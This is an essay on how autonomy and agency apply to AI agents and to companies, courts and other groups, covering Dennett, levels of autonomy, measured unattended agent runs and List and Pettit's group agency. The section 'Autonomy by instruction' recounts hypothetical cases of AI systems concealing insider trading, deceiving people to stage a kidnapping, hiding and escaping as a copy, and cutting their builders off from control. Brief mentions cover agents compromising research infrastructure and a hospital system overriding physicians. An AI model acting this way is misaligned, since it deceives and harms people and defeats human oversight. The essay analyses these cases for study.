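# What autonomy means for AI agents and for human groups

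## Agents, groups and the meanings of autonomy

Autonomy literally means self-rule, but the word describes different properties when applied to machines, organisms, people and organisations. An engineer who calls a vehicle autonomous means that it drives itself. Some philosophers of biology mean that an organism produces and repairs itself. In ethics, an autonomous person is one whose aims are her own. In the philosophy of groups, an autonomous company is one whose decisions nobody could infer from the opinions of its staff. Using the same word for both an AI system and a company causes confusion when comparing them.

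A trading firm with forty employees might give an AI agent an account, a loss limit and an instruction to profit from short-term movements in energy shares. The agent then reads prices and news and places orders all day without anyone approving each one. Is the agent autonomous, and is the firm?

Operational autonomy is the extent to which a system works without a human operator directing or approving its steps. Engineers grade it in levels. The agent is largely autonomous in this sense, up to its loss limit. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) uses roughly the same sense when it defines autonomy as the capacity to perceive, plan, decide and learn "without external control or intervention". It is odd to ask whether the firm has operational autonomy, since human beings carry out most of its steps anyway, though one could ask how much of its work a parent company approves.

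Now suppose the firm's official view is that oil will fall. Its procedure combines separate judgments on supply, demand and interest rates, but most of the people who made those judgments would predict a rise if asked directly. The firm then has independence from members, meaning that its members' views on an issue do not determine its own view on that issue. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have a theory of how this happens. The trading agent lacks this property only trivially, because it has no members, unless it turns out to be a team of several programs.

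The firm also hires replacements for people who leave and earns the money that pays its rent, so it has a fair claim to self-maintenance, which means that a system's own processes produce and sustain it. *What kinds of groups are group agents?* (Lewis-Martin, 2022) defines autonomy this way and adds that such a system runs down or fails if any of those processes stops. The agent earns money too, but it runs only as long as the firm's engineers maintain its servers.

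An agent or group owns its goals if it can examine and revise them and, on some accounts, acquired them in the right way. The agent got its goal from an instruction, and the firm got its goal from its founders. The firm's board can change that goal, though philosophers dispute whether a board's vote counts as the firm revising its own goals. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) gives the examples of the Mars rover and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Both do remarkable things by themselves, but it is not up to them whether to do those things.

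Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil divide the meanings of autonomy a little differently. They group machines that run without human feedback with organisms that keep themselves alive, because both keep going by themselves. The trading agent is a reason to separate the two, since it can run all day unattended while doing nothing to secure its own existence. They also divide ownership of goals into authenticity and self-governance. A system is authentic if its actions trace back to its individual experience and learning. It is self-governing, in the sense that goes back to Kant, if it acts on rules it made for itself, which they think requires some form of consciousness.

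### What makes something an agent

In computer science, calling a trading program an agent is a weak claim, because an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. An automatic door meets that definition. Philosophers usually require more, and Daniel Dennett made the most influential proposal about what else an agent needs.

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) begins with ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can work out its physical constitution and apply the laws of physics (the physical stance), or ignore the physics and assume that it will work as its makers intended, as people do with alarm clocks (the design stance). When both are impractical, one can take the intentional stance and treat the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it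 will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett calls a thing an intentional system if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and in a great many cases, "whatever its innards" (abstract of *Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988).

An obvious objection is that this account applies to everything. Dennett raises it himself with the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but everyone knew that already, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. Attributing them to people, animals and chess computers does help to predict their behaviour, and often no other method is practical. The thermostat is a borderline case, because one can say that it turns off the boiler because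 it believes the room is warm enough, but an engineer can describe what it does without mentioning beliefs.

A second worry is that agency depends on how clever the observer is. Dennett answers by imagining Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something if they did not see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it. So on Dennett's account, observers are free to choose whether to take the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Its success also depends on the level of detail. We cannot use the stance to predict a trader's exact purchases, but we may be able to predict with some confidence that she will not buy utilities today.

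An agent is a system whose behaviour people can usefully explain by the goals it pursues and the beliefs it acts on. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, prefers to treat the success of such an explanation as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. He also considers the agent to be the whole AI system rather than the computer that runs it, just as the person makes choices and the brain is part of the hardware.

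The stance has the same limit on both readings. A record of good predictions covers only the conditions in which people have observed the system, and it doesn't show why the predictions succeed. Judging whether they will hold in very different conditions requires knowing something about the system's mechanism.

### Whether agency depends on the frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the observer a larger role. Its authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, work in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and reward. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and they use four conditions for it, taken largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself does not determine.

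| Condition for agency | What the observer must fix first | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system has a boundary | Where the system ends | A person wielding a stick, with or without the stick |
| It is the source of its own actions | Which causal variables to include | Some choices of variables reveal an agent, and others in the same case do not |
| It has a goal | What separates a meaningful goal from a trivial one | A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees "aims" at 20 degrees |
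| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule adapts if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule does |

The row on goals has some mathematical support. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer, from a system's behaviour, the reward function it is maximising, which is the rule that scores outcomes for it. A function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. Identifying a goal from behaviour therefore requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Because agency requires all four conditions together, Abel and colleagues conclude that any verdict on agency is relative to the full set of choices, which they call a reference frame. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to later work.

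Suppose two people disagree over whether the trading firm is "really" an agent. One draws a boundary around the firm and counts its retreat from oil after heavy losses as adaptation. The other draws a boundary around each of the forty employees and sees no further agent. The two may agree on every event in the firm's history. If Abel and colleagues are right, "really" adds nothing until the two say which frame they are using, and the same applies to a dispute about an AI model. Some frames may still be better than others. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose one, and predictive usefulness in Dennett's sense is one candidate criterion. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on AI safety, draws a blunter conclusion from Dennett, that people should stop debating whether future systems will "be agents" at all.

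Enactivists, who ground agency in the way living things organise themselves, would object to the first row of the table. Lewis-Martin holds that an agent marks itself off from its environment, whatever observers say, and so did Barandiaran and colleagues. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises the latter's conditions as requiring a system to individuate itself rather than depend on an observer to draw the line. Abel and colleagues have therefore borrowed the definition but dropped a part that mattered to its inventors. They would reply that the other three conditions still depend on a frame.

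Timaite and Castelle also raise a sociological objection in *Agents without Agency*. They argue that agency is a status that people ascribe to one another and to things in particular social and legal settings, and that this status carries accountability. They deny that it is a property of individual systems in any frame. They suspect that talk of increasingly autonomous AI agents suits companies that may later want to shift the blame to a neural network.

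### Crowds, markets and group agents

A group agent is an organised group, such as a company or a court, that forms views and goals and acts on them as a unit. Most groups are not group agents. When it starts raining in a park and everyone runs to the same shelter, "the crowd wanted to stay dry" only sums up what each person wanted. The market in which the trading firm operates is a less obvious case, because people say that the market expects lower interest rates. Lewis-Martin treats such talk as shorthand for a pattern in many people's beliefs and behaviour. The market has no procedure for forming a collective view, and nobody acts in its name.

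Some groups fall in between. Friends who plan a dinner, or members of a reading group, share an intention to do something together. What the group does still depends on its members' attitudes, so Lewis-Martin counts these as mere collectives. He argues that a company differs because its aims constrain the staff and not the other way round. His evidence is that Apple did not change fundamentally when Steve Jobs died, and that strikes happen, since a majority could never strike against aims it shared. The evidence from strikes is weaker than it seems, because a sceptic can describe a strike as a dispute between employees and managers, without treating the company as a third party.

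Manuel Velasquez took a similar sceptical view earlier. As Fourie recounts, he maintained that actions always originate in a corporation's members and that the corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. Under the computer scientist's definition, however, a corporation fairly clearly counts as an agent. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, observes that a corporation solves problems and decides how best to reach its goals, and so already fits a leading AI textbook's account of an intelligent agent.

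### Models, copies and AI agents

On the machine side, it helps to distinguish three things. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, fixed by training on data. A language model does nothing while it is stored on a disk. When a computer runs it, the computer uses the parameters to calculate how a piece of text should continue.

A copy is one running process of a model. It shares its parameters with other copies but has its own context (the text it is working from) and its own task. A thousand copies can run at once, and none has access to what the others are doing unless somebody connects them. Experimenters sometimes enforce this separation. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set-up in which every trial is a single request and response in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier trials.

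In current engineering usage, an AI agent is a model plus the software that lets it act: tools, some memory, and rules about what it may do. *AgentFlow* (2026), a paper on analysing such programs, gives an example with two agents. One can search the web and hand work to the other, which can send email, and the two share a memory. A single line of the program requires approval for every email. Removing that line would give the system more operational autonomy without changing the model's capabilities.

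That program could count as one agent or two, depending on whether the boundary goes around the pair with their common memory or around each agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that the question of how many agents there are matters for governing AI and is hard to answer.

### Intelligence, power and legal personhood

None of the four kinds of autonomy is the same as intelligence. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has a good deal of operational autonomy and very little intelligence. AlphaFold is intelligent but has little autonomy, and Chai and Railton note that people do not usually count it as an agent because it only makes predictions. Still, autonomy and intelligence can increase each other. Chai and Railton cite AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and whose play improved as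 its developers removed human input.

Power, the capacity to bring about large effects, is also separate from autonomy. A payment system that moves billions only when a clerk confirms each transfer has great power but hardly any operational autonomy. The vacuum cleaner runs without such confirmation but has little power, since it can only clean the carpet.

Legal personhood is the legal status of being able to hold rights and duties. A newborn has it, as Fourie points out, but cannot sign a contract. Corporations also have it, though legal theorists disagree about why. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) contrasts the view that a corporation exists in law only because a legislature willed it with the realist view that corporations attain some independent reality and have interests of their own. A shell company with a bank account and no staff is a legal person, but hardly anyone would call it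 an agent. The trading agent places orders all day without being a legal person, and the law treats its trades as the firm's.

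## Autonomy as working without a human operator

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) reports that autonomy in robotics usually means "the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period of time". *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (Sanchis, 2007) describes similarly undemanding definitions from 1990s research on autonomous software. Jennings and Wooldridge called a system autonomous if it acts without direct intervention by people or other agents and controls its own actions and internal state. They accepted that this included a thermostat. Franklin and Graesser also required the system to pursue "its own agenda" over time. This excluded a payroll program but, they acknowledged, not a thermostat, whose agenda comes from the person who sets the temperature.

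Sanchis objects that even people do not control all their actions and internal states, so an all-or-nothing definition would deny autonomy to humans. It is better to specify from whom a system is autonomous, and about what. In Castelfranchi's formula, agent X is autonomous from agent Y about goal B. The trading agent in the previous section is autonomous from the trading desk about individual orders, but not about its loss limit. Barber and colleagues proposed four levels of autonomy, which they apply to each goal separately. The levels range from carrying out another's orders to planning for other agents as well as oneself.

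Sanchis's own model adds chance. He built a program that moved between networked computers and listed who was logged in on each. An ordinary rule chose how it travelled, and a random draw could then keep that choice, replace it or end the run. Sanchis thought the draw protected the program from outside command. The draw does make the program harder to steer, but it doesn't make the program any better at working without an operator.

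### The role left to the user

Feng and colleagues define an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to run without its user's involvement, and they rank agents by what remains for the user to do. Their example is an agent asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The request, model and tools stay the same across five levels, and only the division of labour changes. At Level 1 the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code. At Level 2 the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the tasks, though the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At Level 3 the agent plans and does the work but asks the user which literature to pursue. The user can comment or pause the agent, but may have no way to take over. At Level 4 the user only approves, and at Level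 5 the user only observes.

The same scale fits the trading agent:

| Level | User's role | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | A trader picks every trade and asks the agent for price summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | The trader handles oil shares, the agent handles gas, and she can take over its positions |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and trades, and asks her which risks she prefers |
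| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything, but she must confirm large orders |
| 5 | Observer | The agent trades all day and she watches a screen |

The model is the same in every row, so the developer chooses the level of autonomy, and the model's capabilities don't determine it.

The "user" in this definition can be another AI system, so an agent ranks low if a second program approves its every step, even if no human is involved. Operational autonomy concerns only human operators, so the two programs together have a high degree of it. The definition also rates agents by the level of autonomy their designers intended, and agents do not always behave as designed. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mentions that the company discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which nobody could have learned from the agents' intended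 level of autonomy.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency in this sense comes in degrees and grows with the tools an agent can use. They contrast an agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator with one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback. The same system can gain agency while losing autonomy. Suppose the trading firm starts with a program that recalculates the firm's exposure to oil prices all day unsupervised, then gives it a web browser, an email account and access to the broker. The program can now do far more, but it could also lose the firm's money, so the head of trading insists on confirming every order.

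*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to thirty products available at the end of 2025. It put chat assistants at Levels 1 to 3 because they wait for the user's next message. It put browser agents at Levels 4 and 5, and with some of them a user cannot easily step in until the agent has finished. On business platforms, staff work at Level 1 or 2 while they configure an agent, but the finished agent often runs at Level 3 to 5, started by an incoming email or a database change.

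Because of that split, the level of autonomy depends on the period considered. No person is involved during the afternoon when the agent answers emails, but somebody spent two weeks of that month deciding what it should do. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the products. They use "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, not "independent volition". Twenty of the thirty products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and four had none despite running autonomously.

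### A profile in four parts

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) gives each AI agent four scores between 0 and 1, each comparing the agent with its human supervisor. Separate scores can show that an agent is independent in one respect and closely controlled in another, which a single scale cannot. The paper's motivating case is a hospital system that reallocates ventilators based on its own prognoses, overriding the physicians' triage protocol.

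Epistemic autonomy is the degree to which the agent forms its beliefs independently of the supervisor:

$$\alpha^E = 1 - \frac{I(B_a; B_h)}{H(B_a)}$$

$B_a$ and $B_h$ are the beliefs of the agent and the human. The entropy $H(B_a)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain an outsider would be about the agent's beliefs. The mutual information $I(B_a; B_h)$ is how much knowing the human's beliefs would reduce that uncertainty. The score is 0 if the human's beliefs fully determine the agent's and 1 if the two are independent.

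Executive autonomy is the share of the agent's actions that fall outside what the human would approve:

$$\alpha^X = 1 - P(A_a \in A_{\text{app}}), \qquad A_{\text{app}} = \left\{a : \pi_h(a \mid s) > \frac{1}{2|A|}\right\}$$

Here $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the human's policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. With ten possible actions, an action counts as approved if its probability is above 5%.

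Evaluative autonomy is the distance between the agent's utility function and the human's, divided by the largest distance possible:

$$\alpha^D = \frac{\lVert U_a - U_h \rVert_2}{\sup_U \lVert U - U_h \rVert_2}$$

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, here between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Social autonomy compares the communications that the agent starts itself with those that a human directs:

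$$\alpha^S = \frac{|C_{\text{self}}|}{|C_{\text{self}}| + |C_{\text{dir}}| + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when the agent communicates with nobody. The overall figure is a weighted average of the four scores.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's profile can be used to score the trading agent, which answers to the head of trading, and the firm's research department, which answers to the managing director. They define the profile only for artificial agents, so applying it to a department stretches it, and all the numbers here are invented for illustration. Both sets of forecasts have an entropy of 2 bits. The agent's forecasts share half a bit of information with its supervisor's, and the department's share one bit with its own supervisor's. About 15% of the agent's actions and 5% of the department's fall outside the approved set. Both supervisors value lawful profit at 1, unlawful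 profit at 0 and loss at 0.5. The agent, whose instruction mentions only profit, values these three outcomes at 1, 1 and 0, and the department values them at 1, 0 and 0.2. In one day the agent starts 2 exchanges itself and has 7 on instruction, while the department starts 60 and has 19 on instruction.

| Part of the profile | Trading agent (illustrative) | Research department (illustrative) |
| --- | --- | --- |
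| Epistemic | 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75 | 1 − 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Executive | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Evaluative | 1.12/1.5 ≈ 0.75 | 0.3/1.5 = 0.20 |
| Social | 2/(2 + 7 + 1) = 0.20 | 60/(60 + 19 + 1) = 0.75 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The agent scores higher than the department only because the weights are equal. With a weight of 0.7 on social autonomy and 0.1 on each of the others, the department would score 0.60 and the agent 0.30. Tibebu and Shemtaga's main theorem uses the product of the epistemic and executive scores instead. They prove, within their model, that once this product passes a threshold and influence runs in a loop between humans and AI agents, no scheme can both assign responsibility to individual agents and meet four requirements of legitimacy.

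These formulas measure how far an agent differs from its supervisor, not how well it works without one. An agent that runs unwatched for a month but does only what the head of trading would have done scores 0 for executive autonomy. Because mutual information is symmetric, the agent's epistemic score also drops to 0 if the head of trading adopts its forecasts every morning, even though she depends on the agent. A high evaluative score may reflect only a careless instruction, as it does in the table.

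### Autonomy by instruction

David Manheim, who writes on AI risk, described four scenarios in which instructions give an AI agent more autonomy than anyone intended, or as much as someone asked for. He set all four in 2028, about five years after he wrote them.

A financial firm trains a language model to trade and tells it to use only its allotted funds. The model can read much of the firm's internal data, so some of its best strategies are trading ahead of the firm's customers or on inside information. Someone may check the trades each day, but the model's reasoning is opaque, so nobody notices what it is doing. Manheim regards this more as a case of a badly specified goal than as one of autonomy.

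In a hypothetical case, a terrorist group or rogue state asks a system for a plan to blackmail a government into releasing a prisoner. The system must keep the project secret and present the plan before carrying it out. It decides that a kidnapping needs a trial run, so it hires a cab company, says it is organising a surprise birthday party, and has a random person locked in a rented room. Those who asked for the plan then reject it as too risky and erase the logs, without ever learning about the victim. Their purpose was criminal, but the system chose to hold a trial run and decided how to do it.

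A laboratory's test team asks a partly trained model to build an autonomous version of itself. The model hides a copy, which later escapes and tries to work out what an autonomous AI would do. Most countries have banned such systems, so the copy infers that it must be malevolent and begins to hide and gather resources.

Finally, a company instructs its system to be sentient and choose its own goals. The system picks innocuous ones, such as making money and reducing its own failure rate. It pays its builders large dividends and consults them less and less, until they no longer know how to send it instructions. Eventually it controls almost all the capital on earth.

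Manheim concludes that autonomy comes in degrees and that a machine doesn't have to "wake up" to have it. Known failure modes and careless use, he says, are enough to produce it. He argues that if following orders rules out autonomy, then probably nothing could be autonomous, and the concept is mostly a distraction in arguments over whether a disaster was "really" misuse.

He is clearly right about operational autonomy, since the definition doesn't depend on why nobody is supervising. Ownership of goals is harder, because if the last system chooses a goal only because its builders told it to choose, it is unclear whether the goal is still theirs.

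There is some case for answering yes, because a full explanation of why the system is buying up companies has to mention the builders' instruction. But the instruction did not favour that aim over any other. Parents who tell their daughter to choose her own career have not chosen medicine for her if she becomes a doctor. Similarly, the builders did not choose the system's aim, though they are responsible for letting it choose and may deserve a great deal of blame for that.

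The builders may still have authority over the system's goals, though, and they could test this by telling it to drop its projects and sort their email. If it complies, it held its goals only by their permission, whereas if it refuses, obedience to them no longer explains what it does. Even a refusal wouldn't prove that the goals are fully its own, because some philosophers deny that engineered goals ever can be. In Manheim's story, nobody can run this test because the builders have lost their means of sending instructions. The escaped copy differs in that it took its aims from its picture of how an autonomous AI behaves, so it resembles an actor given a part.

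So Manheim may be right that autonomy doesn't help to decide whether a disaster counts as misuse, but it matters a good deal for deciding who can still prevent one. The firm in the first scenario can stop its trading model by closing an account, while the builders in the last scenario have no comparable way to stop what they built.

When ordinary people judge who caused a harm, they seem to care more about who chose the means than about who chose the goal. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far the user and the AI had each caused the losses. When the user had ordered the hacking, the average ratings were 82 for the user and 62 for the AI. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, the averages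 were 51 for the user and 80 for the AI. They changed little when the AI had also chosen the goal (48 and 78). In that version, however, the AI began to seek power unprompted, so the experiment did not test what happens when a user tells an AI to choose its own goals. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking, participants judged the person to be more of a cause than the AI, whether or not the AI had specified the means.

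### How long agents work unattended

The best-known figure in this area is the time horizon reported by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at nearly five hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that this is a poor guide to independence because METR tests models with no human interaction and no real consequences, and because the hours measure human working time, not how long the model runs.

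A more direct measure is how long an agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic measured this in Claude Code, its programming agent, and found a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, Anthropic infers that the models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. That is plausible, though the product and the mix of users were also changing over the same months.

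New users let Claude Code act without their approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had stopped checking each step and instead intervened when something went wrong, so counting approvals alone would overstate how much oversight they had given up. Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

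Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone later reviewed the agents' work.

Newer figures come from OpenAI's researchers, who probably use agents more heavily than almost anyone. In September, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to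 four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

OpenAI cautions that some of that rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Researchers also told the company that agents produce low-quality work that needs close review before anyone builds on it. A task that runs without intervention can therefore still take someone an hour to check.

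The evidence for the longest unattended runs is weaker. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, an executive at a marketing company describes coding agents that worked for 36 to 48 hours with nobody watching. Staff write the requirements beforehand, and the agents divide up the work and review one another's code. The company is reporting its own success and gives no failure rate. If the account is accurate, the agents worked at Level 5 for up to two days, after a period at a much lower level in which people decided what the agents should build.

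### Companies and their operators

The robotics definition gives two opposite answers when applied to a company. The trading firm looks fully autonomous because nobody outside it directs its daily work, but it has hardly any autonomy because people carry out nearly all of its steps. The answers conflict because an AI agent's operator is outside the agent, while the people who carry out a company's acts are parts of the company. Whether the firm counts as autonomous therefore depends on where the observer draws the boundary, as Abel and colleagues argue for any judgment about agency.

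Castelfranchi's three places help because we have to specify from whom the company is autonomous and about what. The trading firm may be autonomous from its bank about which shares to buy, but not about how much to borrow. The five levels also apply fairly well to companies when an outside party takes the user's place. An owner who picks every investment is an operator, a parent company that signs off on large purchases is an approver, and a small shareholder who reads the annual report is close to an observer.

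The two ways of counting give increasingly different results as a firm automates. Suppose the trading firm replaces thirty of its forty employees with AI agents. Far fewer of its acts now pass through a person, but its owners direct it as much as before. Its autonomy has risen sharply when measured against human beings in general, but has not changed when measured against outsiders. The measure against outsiders also misses the loss of human checks. A clerk who processes a payment can refuse, ask a question or call the regulator, but an AI organisation, a team of AI agents that divide work towards a common task, might have no such clerk.

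An agent may also work unattended without making its own decisions. For a population of AI agents to form a society of its own, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) require in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that, among other things, the agents be "the primary locus of decision-making". They argue that the trading programs on today's exchanges do not meet this requirement. The programs interact in great numbers, under strict rules and for profit, but they rigidly execute strategies that people wrote. Lee and colleagues conclude that the society there consists of the firms that operate the programs. Yet such a program can run all day with no one approving its orders, which would put it at Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

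Lee and colleagues treat every collective pattern in such a market as a consequence of human design choices. This is true, but it doesn't show that people decided on every pattern. If two firms each write a program that sells when prices fall, the programs can push each other into a slump that neither firm wanted or decided on, though both firms answer for their programs. Unlike these programs, the model in Manheim's first scenario invents its own strategies. Decisions about how to trade would therefore come from the model, though the firm still decides whether it trades at all.

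Lee and colleagues suggest adjusting an agent's autonomy in experiments by changing the range of actions open to it or how often it is audited. Feng and colleagues would say that the range of actions affects the agent's agency, and that only the audits affect its autonomy.

The requirement about decisions also applies to organisations. A subsidiary that carries out head office's plan for a year without any contact is still following head office's decisions. If the subsidiary's managers draw up the plan, they are making the decisions, even if head office reads every report.

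## When a group is an agent distinct from its members

If a subsidiary's managers draw up its plan but it does only what most of them wanted, it has no independence from its members. Christian List and Philip Pettit worked out how a group can gain this independence, most fully in their book *Group Agency* (2011), and List has since compared such groups with AI systems. Kang's thesis at National Taiwan University, *Can Groups Be Agents?* (2015), divides their argument into the claims that groups can be agents and that these agents have a certain autonomy from their members.

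An agent in List and Pettit's sense has beliefs about how things are, desires about how they should be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. It must also be reasonably rational, which means that its beliefs fit the facts, its actions follow from its beliefs and desires, and its attitudes are consistent with one another. List and Pettit focus mostly on consistency, because a group can contradict itself even when none of its members does.

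### The discursive dilemma

*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend, 2013) illustrates the problem with a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant owes damages for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if a contract forbade him to do something (P) and he did it anyway (Q).

| | P: was there a contract? | Q: did he do what it forbade? | P and Q: is he liable? |
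| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, generalises it as the discursive dilemma and thinks any group that avows purposes will eventually face it.

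A different voting threshold wouldn't help. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can give every member's vote equal weight, treat every proposition alike, work whatever the members think, and always produce a complete and consistent set of views. For the three judges the proof is short. Under such a rule, whether the court accepts a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. In the table, P has two supporters, Q has two, and so does the denial of "P and Q". If two supporters are enough, the court accepts all three and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, the court must reject P and accept its denial, which has one supporter. But then one supporter is enough, so the court must also accept "P and Q", and it contradicts itself again. (Kenneth Arrow's earlier theorem about ranking options, which is behind the problem of voting cycles, is a close relative.)

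So the court has to give something up. With the same three judges, different procedures lead to these results:

| How the court decides | P | Q | P and Q | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote on every question | Yes | Yes | No | Consistency |
| Majority vote on the premises only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Equal treatment of the questions |
| Majority vote on the conclusion only | No view | No view | No | Any view on the reasons |
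| Unanimity | No view | No view | No view | A verdict |
| Judge 2 decides alone | Yes | No | No | Equal weight for the judges |

List and Pettit favour voting on the premises, which they call the premise-based procedure. The judges vote on P and on Q, and the verdict follows logically from the results. The court then holds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think he isn't.

As Townsend points out, a group can even adopt a view that every member rejects. Suppose the trading firm forecasts a fall in oil prices if and only if it expects supply to grow, demand to weaken and interest rates to rise. Three analysts each accept two of these premises, and each rejects a different one. Every premise passes by two votes to one, so the firm forecasts a fall that none of the analysts expects.

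The firm could also divide the work so that each analyst judges only one premise. Kang calls this the distributed version of the procedure. The firm would then have a forecast for oil even if none of its analysts had formed one.

### Dependence on the members as a whole

List and Pettit think a group's views come only from its members. If the judges' views on all the questions stay the same, so do the court's. They call this holistic supervenience. "Holistic" means that the court's verdict depends on the judges' views on all the questions together, and that their views on liability alone don't settle it.

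In a second court, the first judge again accepts P and Q, but the other two accept P and reject Q. As in the first court, one judge thinks the defendant is liable and two think he is not. This time, however, Q fails by two votes to one, so the court finds for the defendant. The two courts reach opposite verdicts even though their judges hold the same opinions about liability.

The judges' opinions about liability are therefore not sufficient to determine the verdict. As Kang reports, List and Pettit call this weak autonomy. The opinions are also not necessary, because the votes on the premises already determine the verdict. They call this strong autonomy.

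Many different sets of opinions can also produce the same verdict. Each judge can hold one of four combinations of views on P and Q, so a court of three has 64 possible sets of opinions. In 16 of those, the premise-based procedure makes the defendant liable, and in six of the 16 most judges think he isn't. If all 64 were equally likely, the dilemma would arise about 9% of the time. Judges in a real court hear the same evidence and tend to agree, so the figure there is probably lower.

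List and Pettit describe the autonomy of groups as epistemological rather than ontological. Outsiders rarely know which propositions a group treats as premises or who voted on them. They can still predict the group, criticise it and make demands on it if they treat it as an agent with views of its own, but not if they look only at individuals. Kang finds this kind of autonomy too weak, because if a group's views reduced to its members' views, our ignorance of the details wouldn't make the group a separate entity.

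Kang is right that ignorance alone proves little. But the two courts show more than ignorance, because even an observer who knew every judge's opinion about liability could not tell the courts' verdicts apart. She would need to know the judges' opinions on the other questions and the rule that combined them. This independence is modest, and it holds for one issue at a time.

### Why inconsistency matters to a court

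Townsend asks why anybody should mind if a majority contradicts itself. In his example, a television station asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. One would replace *Game of Thrones*, another would replace *Mad Men*, and the third would keep both. So a majority wants diving to replace one of the programmes, but there is also a majority against dropping *Game of Thrones* and another against dropping *Mad Men*. The station may have a scheduling problem, but the viewers have made no mistake, because a different pair makes up the majority on each question.

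The same is true of the judges, so something else must explain why the court can't ignore the contradiction. Pettit attributes this to the court's purpose. The court must either order the defendant to pay or dismiss the claim, and a group that acts on contradictory views will commit itself to things it can't do. Townsend adds that if the viewers pooled their money and bought the station, they would have to deal with the contradiction too.

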